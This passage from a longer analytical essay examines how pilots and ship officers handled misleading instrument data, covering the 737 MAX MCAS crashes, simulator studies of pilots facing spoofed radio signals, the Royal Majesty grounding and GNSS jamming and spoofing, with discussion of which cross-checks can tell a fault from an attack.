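The aircraft also carried standby instruments with their own pressure probe and ports. Barshi and colleagues argue that the unreliable-airspeed checklist could have led the crew to a trustworthy reading and shown them that they were not about to stall. The captain asked for the first steps of that procedure about a minute after lift-off and got no response. When he asked for the checklist later, the first officer took more than a minute to find it. Even if the crew had completed it, the checklist would have resolved only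 their uncertainty about airspeed, without explaining the trim.

Meanwhile the captain found two ways to counter MCAS without knowing that it existed. About two minutes after lift-off, the flaps came up, the nose-down trim began, and he ordered the flaps out again. That disabled MCAS, and Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. But nobody knew why the trouble had eased. About two and a half minutes later the flaps came up again, and the recording contains no discussion of them. After that, the captain reversed each nose-down movement with the thumb switches, more than 20 times, and kept the aircraft flying for another five minutes.

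The captain never said that he had been trimming the nose up. The pilots told controllers that they had a flight control problem, and the first officer was busy with the airspeed checklist. The captain then handed him the controls. By KNKT's timeline, the automatic trim ran nose down for 23 seconds of the next minute, while the first officer trimmed nose up for 10. Towards the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, which could not stop MCAS. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain was also talking to the controller, and answered "it's ok". The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after take-off.

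Trimming worked only while the captain was doing it. A pilot who had realised that something was repeatedly pushing the nose down could have warned his colleague to keep trimming, or looked for the checklist that would stop it. KNKT found that the crew never identified a runaway stabiliser. They appear to have believed until the end that their main problem was unreliable instruments. The instruments were unreliable, but that was only part of the problem.

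### Ethiopian Airlines 302

By March 2019, pilots had been told much more about this failure. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the repeated nose-down trim that a false angle of attack could cause. The addition instructed pilots to move the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The NTSB says Boeing had given all operators information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators required operators to pass on instructions but not to give formal training.

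On 10 March 2019, shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The NTSB believes a bird most likely knocked off the sensor's vane. The stick shaker started and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as on the Lion Air flights. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed nose down for 9 seconds, and the captain reversed only part of it. He fully reversed a second movement, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose down from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and appear, from the recorder data, to have used them.

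This crew used the cutout switches after two MCAS movements, sooner than the 28 October crew, who landed. They evidently recognised that the trim was the problem. But the cutout stops further trim movement without reversing earlier movement, so they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The 28 October crew had been trimming back against MCAS before they cut the power, so they probably had much less force to hold.

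The NTSB reports that about 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim movements of a kind that only the thumb switches produce. Someone had apparently restored power to the trim motor, perhaps to make those switches work again. That also let MCAS drive the motor again, and five seconds after the nose-up movements it trimmed nose down for the last time.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

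Before certification, Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. It classed this hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the class determined how strict the design's safety requirements would be. Boeing chose this class because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

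Boeing tested pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a false angle of attack, so the stick shaker did not activate and no messages about airspeed or altitude appeared. The test pilots faced one problem with fairly clear signs, whereas the real crews had to notice the trim problem amid several alarms, including a stall warning when they were just above the ground.

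The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended requiring manufacturers to account for every alert that a failure can trigger, and requiring systems that help pilots see which action to take first.

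The finding about the assumptions is well supported, since no crew went straight to the runaway procedure after the first movement. It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the alarms. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts narrow people's attention, but all three crews had the alarms, so we cannot tell from these flights what they would have done without them. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous runaway, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds, stopped when a pilot trimmed against it and then started again. This pattern may have made the problem harder to recognise even without the alarms.

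### Design or crew performance

Investigators still disagree about how much to blame the pilots. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing and concluded that repeated MCAS inputs had put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive. The NTSB replied, in comments quoted by Aviation Week, that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading. French investigators also criticized the Ethiopian report.

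The Indonesian investigators blamed the crash of flight 610 partly on the inadequate design and certification of MCAS, and partly on the crew's poor communication and poor handling of the aircraft and checklists. Instructors had noted similar weaknesses during training. In 2014, for example, the first officer failed to identify the right emergency checklist in a simulator.

The NTSB is probably right that the Ethiopian flight was recoverable for a time. Both Lion Air captains showed that the thumb switches could counter MCAS, and one showed that the cutout switches could then stop it. But this is a weak defence of the design, because the safety case depended on ordinary crews finding the remedy quickly while alarms pointed to other problems. If licensed airline pilots like those on flight 610 could not be relied on to recognise the failure, Boeing needed either a design that did not depend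 on their doing so or training that made recognition likely.

Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false angle reading, and never trims further than a pilot can overcome with the control column. A single bad sensor should no longer set off repeated nose-down trim, even if the crew hasn't worked out what is wrong.

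## Airline pilots under simulated radio attack

The alarms on the 737 MAX flights came from a faulty sensor, but a false radio signal can mislead a crew even when every part of the aircraft is working. Airliners rely on radio signals from the ground, satellites and other aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, reports increasing interference with satellite navigation on real flights. Researchers have used simulators to study how pilots react to other kinds of false signal.

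Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues reported in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020) how 30 airline pilots handled false signals. All were qualified on the Airbus A320, or had been before moving to larger Airbus aircraft. Each flew alone in a commercial flight simulator, which ran on two gaming computers with general-purpose controls. An experimenter pressed buttons when the pilot asked and played the air traffic controller, but did not help with decisions.

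After a practice flight, the pilots flew the same half-hour route three more times, each time with a different attack. All the pilots faced the attacks in the same order. They knew from the recruitment material that the study was about aviation cyber security, but not which systems would be affected or when.

### A terrain alarm just before landing

In one flight, the approach to Birmingham looked normal until the pilot was about 500 feet above the ground, when an automatic voice called "Terrain, terrain, pull up." The voice came from the ground-proximity warning system, which alerts crews when the ground seems to be approaching too fast.

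Pilots normally respond to this alarm by immediately climbing steeply. Below 1,000 feet above the airport, they may continue if they are certain of their position. Twenty of the 30 aborted the landing, most of them within 100 feet of the alarm, and described the choice as automatic. Of the 10 who landed, seven had decided the alarm was spurious. Five pilots said the good weather had allowed them to disregard it.

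The alarm sounded again on the second approach. Of the 20 pilots still flying, 11 switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one aborted again and switched the system off on the third approach, so 12 eventually disabled it. No pilot said they would trust the system later in the flight.

The alarm depends on a radar instrument that measures height above the ground. In the simulator, the height display did not change when the false alarm sounded. On a real aircraft, a false signal could affect both the display and the alarm, so the simulator may have shown the pilots a contradiction between the two that they would not see in flight.

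### Traffic that nobody else could see

The collision-avoidance system first shows a nearby aircraft in amber and announces "traffic". If the aircraft comes closer, the system commands the pilot to climb, descend or hold the current vertical speed, and the pilot must comply within seconds. Pilots can switch the system to a traffic-only setting, which gives no commands, or to standby, which stops it from detecting other aircraft.

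During the second type of attack, the display showed nonexistent aircraft closing in from different angles, up to ten times in one flight. While the system was at its full setting, all but one of the pilots obeyed its commands. Twenty-six lowered the setting, after an average of 4.5 commands. Fifteen left it on traffic-only and 11 ended on standby, including two who switched straight to it.

Three of the four who kept the full setting thought the alerts were false but considered turning the system down too risky. The fourth did not know how to turn it down in the simulator. Six pilots took further avoiding action, such as climbing above their planned cruising altitude. Two more returned to the airport they had left, although the paper elsewhere reports four diversions.

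Most pilots worked out that the traffic was false. They mentioned how often the commands came, how oddly the intruders moved, and that the controller could not see them. Some said they normally receive at most one such command a year. If, for example, a pilot flew 500 times a year and received one genuine command a year at random, two or more would occur on the same flight about once in 500,000 flights. Real commands may cluster in crowded airspace, but four or five in half an hour would still be strong evidence that the traffic was false.

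The other two cues are harder to carry over to a real cockpit. The researchers acknowledge that more realistic flight patterns would have been less likely to make the pilots suspicious. The experimenter played the controller and knew there was no traffic. A real controller's radar relies partly on signals that aircraft transmit, as it did when the Lion Air crew asked for their altitude, so it may not be a fully independent check.

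### A landing beam that led too high

The third attack set off no alarm. Pilots followed the glideslope beam down as usual, and their instruments showed them on the correct path even though they were about 350 feet above it and heading for the far end of the runway.

Lights beside the runway revealed the error. A pilot on the correct angle sees two red lights and two white ones. These pilots were too high, so all four lights appeared white. The lights do not use the radio beam, so they provide an independent check on it. Pilots could also compare their height with the height printed on the approach chart.

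Twenty-six pilots aborted the first approach, at an average height of 930 feet. The researchers estimate that this left just over a minute before touchdown. The other four saw that they were too high, corrected their path by eye and landed. Abort heights varied much more than after the terrain alarm, with a standard deviation of 236 feet compared with 51. Many pilots said that everything had looked fine at first. Some thought they would have found the error very late in thick cloud or fog, when the lights might have come into view only moments before landing.

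On later approaches, the 26 pilots' choices depended on how precisely they thought they had located the problem. Eight kept using the part of the landing system that lines the aircraft up with the runway, because they believed only the vertical guidance was wrong. Eleven could not identify the problem precisely and abandoned the whole landing system. Nine of them switched to a satellite-based approach, and two followed directions from a controller watching radar. Six other pilots landed by eye, and one used a different radio beacon.

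### Knowing that an alert is false without knowing why

Pilots had an innocent explanation for the bad glideslope. Some told the researchers they had met faulty glideslopes in normal flying. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, explains that buildings, vehicles and other aircraft can distort the beam, and that instructors teach pilots to expect this. Pilots have also sent NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System more than 300 reports of erratic landing guidance, according to a figure quoted in Miyata's *Comparison of Wireless Attack Impacts on Critical Avionic Safety and Guidance Systems*.

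In one familiar fault, the glideslope beam reflects off the ground and creates a second, much steeper path, which pilots recognise because the aircraft has to descend unusually fast. The simulated false glideslope had the normal angle, so a pilot who noticed this could have ruled out that fault, but not another innocent explanation, distortion by a passing aircraft.

False terrain alarms can also have innocent causes. The earlier version describes unexplained alarms on approach to one airport, which investigators traced to a nearby military radar that had unintentionally interfered with the aircraft's equipment. So a pilot who correctly concludes that an outside signal is causing the alarms still doesn't know whether it is an attack.

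The cues the pilots used are good for telling a false alert from a real danger, but much worse for telling an attack from a fault. Real traffic is very unlikely to produce a burst of collision commands, but a defective receiver perhaps could. Four white lights show that the aircraft is too high, whether the beam is distorted or forged. These cues may be about as likely in a fault as in an attack.

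The study cannot show how many pilots suspected an attack. The interviewers asked about workload, trust, safety and confidence, but had no set question about what pilots thought had caused the problem. They also explained each attack during the debriefing. A pilot who treated an attack as a broken instrument could therefore still count as having handled it well. Smith and colleagues say most pilots handled the attacks in much the same way as faults.

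Smith and colleagues argue that crews should handle faults and attacks in nearly the same way. This seems right for the immediate response, since an unreliable glideslope is unsafe to follow whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the pilot chooses a replacement. After an ordinary glideslope fault, the other landing aids are probably sound, but an attacker who forged one signal may have interfered with another. A pilot who suspects an attack therefore has reason to use the runway lights or a controller's directions rather than a second radio aid. The pilot also has reason to tell the controller, who can warn the aircraft behind.

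### The cost of switching off a warning

Pilots had sensible reasons for disabling the alarms. Each collision command required an abrupt climb or descent, which could injure people not wearing seat belts or bring the aircraft close enough to others to set off their alerts. The alarms also left the pilots less time for other work. The pilots said there is no checklist for false collision alerts, and many considered a quieter cockpit worth the loss of the system. Obeying false alerts can also be hazardous on real flights. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Vulnerabilities* (2024) lists uncoordinated, very steep climbs after terrain alerts among the effects of interference with satellite navigation.

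But a later alarm in the same flight may be real. Five phantom aircraft do not make a real one less likely to appear, and a pilot who has left the assigned altitude to avoid phantoms may be more likely to meet a real aircraft. If the system were on standby, it would not warn the pilot.

As an invented example, suppose the pilot expects five more false commands before landing, and the chance of a situation that needs a genuine command is 1 in 1,000. Let F be the harm from one unnecessary manoeuvre and M the harm from missing a genuine command. The average harm is 5 × F if the pilot leaves the system on and M/1,000 if the pilot switches it off, so switching off is better only if M is less than 5,000 times F. A mid-air collision is far more than 5,000 times worse than an unnecessary manoeuvre, but most missed commands would not end in a collision, because controllers and the other crew also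 keep aircraft apart, so reasonable pilots could disagree about whether to switch the system off.

The traffic-only setting avoids much of this dilemma. The pilot no longer has to obey commands but still sees nearby aircraft, including any real ones, and can ask the controller about each. Fifteen pilots stayed on that setting, while 11 went on to standby and lost the traffic information too. The terrain warning had no intermediate setting in this experiment. Most of the pilots who switched it off said they were sure of their position, and the land around Birmingham is mostly flat. Pilots need the warning most in mountains or poor visibility, where they would also have less evidence that it was false.

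One pilot compared the collision alerts to "crying wolf". Psychologists use the phrase to describe how repeated false alarms make people slower or unwilling to respond to a true one. Smith's team measured distrust only during that flight, so the results do not show whether a pilot would hesitate at a genuine command a week later.

### When a controller warns of an attack

Two years earlier, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, tested 22 pilots who were told the study was about cockpit design rather than cyber-attacks. The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator, and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching a radio beacon. A needle in the cockpit points to the beacon and swings round when the aircraft passes over it. For half the pilots, the needle swung round 8 miles too early.

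Each pilot flew the approach five times, and two of these counted for the experiment. In one of the two, the controller warned that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" that might have compromised its systems. The controller did not name the systems, then ruled out further radio contact, so the pilots could not ask which ones. Pilots in the group without the early needle swing also heard the warning, and for them it was a false alarm.

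The researchers counted a turn as correct if the pilot made it after the 3.8-mile point. Pilots also rated their workload from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Average workload | Correct turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, no warning | 24 | 11 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37 | 8 of 11 |
| Attack, no warning | 49 | 4 of 10 |
| Attack, true warning | 42 | 7 of 10 |

More than half of the attacked pilots who had no warning thought they had already passed the beacon and turned at once. They trusted the needle over their own sense of where they were. Gontar and colleagues report that pilots did not consider a cyber attack when diagnosing the problem.

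They explain this with a model of how people detect deception on the internet. A person first notices that something doesn't fit, then thinks of possible explanations, tests each one and combines the results into a judgement. Someone who never thinks of deception cannot conclude that it has happened, however carefully they test the other explanations. The controller's warning raised the possibility of deception, and Smith and colleagues' recruitment material may have done the same.

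The attack also affected trust and where the pilots looked. Without a warning, attacked pilots rated their trust in the aircraft's systems at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 for the others. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes for 25 seconds from the start of the attack. Attacked pilots without a warning spent 35% of their looking time on the basic flying instruments, such as those for speed and altitude, and 47% on the navigation instruments. In normal flight, the shares were 60% and 27%. Looking at the navigation display is a sensible way to investigate a strange needle, but a pilot flying by hand also has to watch the speed and altitude.

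False warnings caused similar problems. Pilots whose aircraft was working normally spent only 39% of their looking time on the basic instruments after the warning, and three of the 11 then turned at the wrong point. They may have entered what psychologists call state suspicion, a temporary uncertainty in which people search for explanations and believe that someone may intend harm.

### Whether warnings help

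Taken at face value, the warning led to three more correct turns among the 10 attacked pilots and three fewer among the 11 who were not attacked. At those rates, it would improve decisions overall only if at least about 48% of warnings were true, which would be hard to achieve if attacks are rare.

The 48% is only a rough guide, because the differences the warning made within each group were not statistically significant. Also, pilots who heard the warning in the first of their two test flights already had a cyber attack in mind during the second, when no warning came. This could have improved the results for flights without a warning.

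The difference between attacked and unattacked pilots is statistically stronger, but it also has weaknesses. The test treated each pilot's two flights as if two different people had flown them. Despite random assignment, the attacked pilots were also far more experienced, averaging about 6,060 flying hours while the others averaged about 950. More experience would normally help, so this does not obviously explain why the attacked group did worse. However, older pilots used to the autopilot might be less practised at following needles by hand.

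A more specific warning would probably work better. Pilots told the researchers they had wanted to know which components were affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend warnings that name the suspect system, state how certain the threat is and suggest what to do, though they did not test any. A warning that the beacon signal was doubtful would have given these pilots a reason to check their position against other beacons before turning, while still letting them trust the rest of the aircraft.

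### False data that looked like routine paperwork

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) also misled airline pilots about the purpose of its simulator trials when it invited them, according to *What the Hack Happened to the Flight Deck* (Buch, Geister and colleagues, 2019). The trials used a full replica of an A320 cockpit on a moving platform. There were seven simulated flights from Munich to Hanover, each with three attacks. In most flights, an airline pilot acted as captain and monitored the flight while a member of staff flew the aircraft.

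The crews' success depended heavily on what kind of false information they received.

| What the crew saw | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A revised load sheet, the document that gives the aircraft's weight and balance, before take-off | Accepted on 6 of 7 flights |
| A new route, sent during the flight | Rejected on both flights |
| A frozen flight computer, with no map or autopilot | Noticed at once on both flights |
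| A stored approach path that led too low | Noticed on 5 of 6 flights by comparing altitudes with the chart |

Load sheets often change before departure, so a new one looked routine. The crews who accepted it set the stabiliser wrongly, and the nose began to rise too early in the take-off run. Some pilots said that in real life they would have looked further into such a large change. The researchers concluded that crews had too few ways to check whether an update was correct.

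Normal procedure already included a check of the route and the approach path against a source independent of the suspect data. Crews have to agree a change of route with air traffic control, so a false one would soon have been discovered. The approach chart gave the correct altitude at each distance from the runway, and the monitoring pilot was supposed to compare it with the instruments. On the one flight where nobody made the comparison, the crew descended to the minimum permitted altitude, could not see the runway and climbed away safely.

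The frozen computer was the easiest failure to notice and to explain as an ordinary fault. Airline pilots train for the loss of this computer, and once the crews knew they could still control the aircraft and navigate by other instruments, they treated the failure as routine. They had identified it correctly and had no evidence on the flight deck that someone had caused it.

The trials also included false satellite positions. No pilot linked any of the problems to a cyber attack. In the four kinds of attack shown in the table, crews noticed the problem or rejected the false data in 10 of 17 cases, so they were far better at catching bad information than at recognising sabotage. With only seven flights, the exact proportions are unreliable. Still, because the pilots had no hint that the trials concerned security, their failure to suspect an attack is better evidence of how an unsuspecting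 crew would react than anything from Smith's volunteers.

### No ordinary faults for comparison

None of the three studies can measure whether pilots distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault, because none included ordinary faults for them to judge. Smith's team compared attacks with faults only in discussion. Gontar and colleagues included flights without an attack, but the needle worked normally in those flights. Their experiment therefore measured the effect of a false needle swing, and a broken beacon might have produced the same workload, loss of trust and early turns.

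The DLR result is the closest to a hit rate for recognising attacks, and it is zero. Pilots may be unable to recognise attacks, or they may sensibly assume a fault, the more common cause, when both explanations fit what they see. An experiment to separate these possibilities would need to include both attacks and faults, ask pilots to name the cause each time, and give them a check that produces different results for an attack and a fault.

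Smith's findings have other limits. The researchers think pilots who expected a cyber experiment were probably more alert than usual, and they call the results a "best case". By the later flights, the pilots had also learned that each one would contain something false. But they had no colleague to share the work or question their reasoning, and 26 of the 30 said the simulator set-up had limited them, eight of them heavily. For each attack, at least 27 of the 30 said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft. They said this to the experimenter who had just watched them fly, which may have made them less willing to admit doubts.

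## Wrong satellite positions at sea and in the air

Researchers produced the false signals in those experiments, but crews of real ships and aircraft encounter false signals in satellite navigation. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS). A receiver can also give a wrong position because of an ordinary fault, and one such fault led a cruise ship aground in 1995.

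### A loose cable on the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. About 34 hours later, with 1,509 people on board, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the GPS antenna cable, which had separated at the connector about 52 minutes into the voyage. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where someone could have tripped over it, but investigators could not establish why it separated.

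Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate did not correct for wind and current, which carried the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot.

The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second and then showing "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the officers' console. The installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blank data or a position that stopped changing. This receiver sent plausible, changing coordinates labelled as GPS, and the autopilot steered by them.

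All the officers testified that they had not seen the letters, although they knew what the letters meant and went to that screen every hour to copy down the ship's position. On the way to Boston, there were none of the signs they had learned to expect from earlier GPS trouble. When something blocked the satellites, the position jumped, the map on the radar display moved about, and a loud alarm usually sounded.

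### The signs they explained away

On the second evening, the chief officer was looking for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. A target appeared on the radar at about the expected time, bearing and distance. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles from the entrance buoy. The two buoys flash in different patterns, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the one he passed. He thought he didn't need to see it because the GPS showed the ship on course.

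The second officer took over at 20:00. His lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. A lookout then reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. The captain discovered the error only after the ship swerved unexpectedly. He ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar at a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, but it was too late to turn.

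A missing buoy has plausible innocent explanations, and perhaps one strange light does too. But the second officer dismissed both because he trusted the GPS position, which they gave him reason to doubt. He never asked what was wrong with the receiver, let alone whether someone had interfered with it.

### Three checks with one source

The officers seemed to have plenty of confirmation of the ship's position. The map display showed the ship on its track, and so did the hourly positions they plotted by hand on a paper chart. The autopilot also had an alarm that compared the receiver's position with its own estimate and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres.

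The map and the chart both used coordinates from the same receiver, so they would have agreed wherever the ship was. The alarm had a less obvious flaw. The autopilot made its own estimate by dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed instrument as the receiver. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning too, both calculations left out the same drift:

receiver's position = true position − drift

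autopilot's estimate = true position − drift

The difference between them stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted. By the end, the drift was more than 150 times the alarm's limit.

The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used transmitters on land. The Loran-C position was correct when the captain had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the error, which must already have been many miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

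Whether a check is independent depends on the cause it is meant to detect. A second GPS receiver with its own antenna would have exposed the loose cable, because it would have kept receiving satellite signals. It would help much less against a false signal from outside, which would reach both antennas and could give both receivers the same wrong position.

### Jamming and spoofing

**Jamming** drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so receivers lose their position. **Spoofing** replaces the real signals with false ones that receivers accept, so they calculate the wrong position. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, a safety bulletin issued in July 2026, explains that crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, while spoofing can take longer to detect. No cockpit alert tells pilots which of the two is happening, and each can cause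 side effects that look like the other's.

Jamming and spoofing often come together. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, says strong jamming makes receivers lose the real satellites. They then search for anything that resembles a satellite signal and lock onto the false ones. On a ship's bridge, the position might disappear and then come back wrong. But jamming alone can also produce a wrong position if the receiver falls back on dead reckoning, as the Royal Majesty's did.

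It can be hard to establish whether interference caused an accident. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British office that issues warnings to merchant ships, had said that several vessels were reporting GPS interference in the Red Sea, as gCaptain reported. According to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025), the ship's tracking data made large jumps and at one point placed it some 80 km inland. Outside analysts concluded that spoofing had probably caused the grounding, but according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the shipping company had not confirmed this.

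The tracking data are good evidence of interference. Ships broadcast their own GPS positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a jump inland suggests that the receiver on board was getting false signals. But the data don't show what the officers believed or steered by. Any officer would reject a position in the desert, though a subtler error could have led them onto the shoal. To find out, investigators would need evidence like they had for the Royal Majesty, such as testimony from the bridge. The official warning established only that there was interference in the area, so interference remains a suspected cause of the grounding.

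### False positions, clocks and terrain in the air

The most recent figures for airliners come from *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association, IATA. Aircraft in IATA's data programme lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025. The aircraft record these losses automatically, so the rise does not depend on how willing pilots are to report them. However, the figures count only lost signals, as IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing, and they do not include what crews thought had happened.

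A false satellite position can affect systems not obviously connected with navigation. One type of terrain warning system compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the ground, so a wrong position can trigger a "pull up" warning when there is no terrain ahead. EASA lists such alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Terrain alerts take priority over traffic alerts, so a false one could override a real warning about another aircraft.

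Satellite signals also set clocks. EASA warns that a wrong time or date can disrupt fuel calculations and cause the aircraft to discard text messages from air traffic control. These effects may continue after the aircraft has left the affected area. In IATA's data from about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. A crew still seeing a wrong position long after leaving the area could easily mistake the effects of interference for a broken receiver.

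Repeated interference may also change how pilots treat real warnings. According to the summary in RNTF's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide for pilots lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects. This change can begin with switching off false alarms, as some pilots did in the simulator.

### What each check can show

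Suppose a ship's display shows it in the shipping lanes when it is 17 miles to the west. The cause could be a loose antenna cable, as on the Royal Majesty, or a false signal. The table compares what an officer could expect from each check in the two cases.

| Check | Loose antenna cable | False satellite signals | Helps to identify interference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar ranges | Contradict the display | Contradict the display | No |
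| Visual bearings | Contradict the display | Contradict the display | No |
| Depth | Probably contradicts the display | Probably contradicts the display | No |
| Ground beacons | Contradict the display | Contradict the display | No |
| Inertial navigation | Moves away from the display slowly | May differ from it suddenly | Somewhat |
| Clock time | Stays about right | May jump | Yes, if it jumps |
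| Reports from nearby craft | Others have no trouble | Others often have the same trouble | Yes |

**Radar ranges** are distances to charted objects such as a coastline. They don't use satellites, but the officer has to identify the object correctly. The Royal Majesty's chief officer matched a real radar echo to the wrong buoy. Ranges to two or three objects make such a false match much less likely.

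**Visual bearings** are compass directions to objects the officer can see. The point where two bearings cross on the chart gives the ship's position. At night, the pattern of a light's flashes helps identify the light. An officer who looked for the red lights of Nantucket on the chart would have found them useful.

Depth readings are more useful for disproving a position than for confirming one, because many places have the same depth. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm should have been set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was set to zero, the setting for harbour. The NTSB estimates that depth readings might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

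Ground beacons give aircraft a direction or distance from a transmitter on land, and Loran-C did a similar job for ships. EASA advises pilots to monitor their position with these beacons when they suspect spoofing, and asks national authorities to keep the beacons working. An attacker could forge a beacon too, but would have to do so separately from the satellite signals.

These four checks are the best for safety because they help the crew find out where they are, but they do little to distinguish a loose cable from a false signal, since the result of each check is about equally likely in either case.

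**Inertial navigation** calculates position by measuring every acceleration and turn from a known starting point. It needs no radio signals, and its errors build up gradually. If the satellite position suddenly jumps several miles and the inertial position does not, the craft did not make that jump. Pilots can also compare speeds. Boeing (2026) lists abnormal differences between ground speed and true airspeed among the observed effects of interference. The difference should match the wind, so a gap of 150 knots in light winds means that one of the two speeds is wrong.

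A sudden jump in position makes interference more likely than a slow drift does, but doesn't prove it. The Royal Majesty's position had jumped on earlier voyages, probably because something had blocked the antenna's view of the satellites. An attacker can also avoid a jump by moving the false position gradually. Some aircraft use satellite positions to correct the inertial system, so false signals can corrupt both, and comparing the two is no longer an independent check.

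Clock time can better distinguish a lost antenna from false signals. A receiver that has lost its antenna keeps time with its internal clock, which drifts very little in a day. False signals may carry a false time, and both Boeing and EASA report shifts in time or date. EASA advises crews to compare satellite time with another source, and a wristwatch is enough to catch a large shift. A jump in satellite time is therefore evidence of interference, although some older receivers also show the wrong date when the GPS week counter resets, about every 20 years. The correct time is only weak evidence against interference, because a careful attacker can send it.

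Reports from nearby craft can tell a crew their true position and suggest why their instruments are wrong. On the evening of the grounding, two fishing boats saw a large cruise ship where such ships did not normally go, and one of them tried to radio it. The call conveyed no urgency, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer had not responded. A clearer message would have told him where he was. If the fishermen had also said that their own GPS was working, he would have had reason to suspect the ship's receiver.

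Crews who check their position with someone else need to know where that person's information comes from. The same false signals can corrupt the position that a neighbouring ship broadcasts on AIS, as the engineer Zak Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*. IATA advises pilots to check their location with air traffic control before they start troubleshooting. The controller's answer, like the altitude that the Lion Air crew asked for, is an independent check only if it does not come from the aircraft's own transmissions.

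### When many craft have the same error

Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages to the local traffic service. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) found that aircraft and fixed monitoring stations on land had also recorded problems within the same hour. The tracking data for at least seven vessels showed sudden jumps, and one container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots.

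The radio calls made a bad antenna very unlikely, though an officer on one of these ships who looked only at the receiver might have blamed one. The ships' errors almost certainly shared a cause. Even if each ship had a 1 in 100 chance of a receiver fault in that hour, which is far too high, the chance that seven particular ships would all have separate faults is 1 in 100 trillion.

When many receivers go wrong at once, the cause need not be an attacker. A software error could affect every receiver of one model, and a solar storm can disrupt satellite signals over a wide area. Investigators can narrow down the cause by checking whether the problem affects different kinds of equipment and whether it stops at the edge of a region. Off California, one such problem affected ships, aircraft and ground stations across more than 100 miles, which points to something in the local radio environment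 rather than a fault in one product.

Six days later, the minutes of the local harbour safety committee recorded that Coast Guard staff and their partners had identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward consider the jumps consistent with spoofing, but the passage they quote from the minutes does not describe the test's signals. Someone had planned the test, though there is no sign that anyone meant to mislead the ships. The officers could have worked out that night that the trouble came from outside their ships, but they had no way to tell whether it was a test or an attack.

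## Falsified instruments in plants and unmanned vehicles

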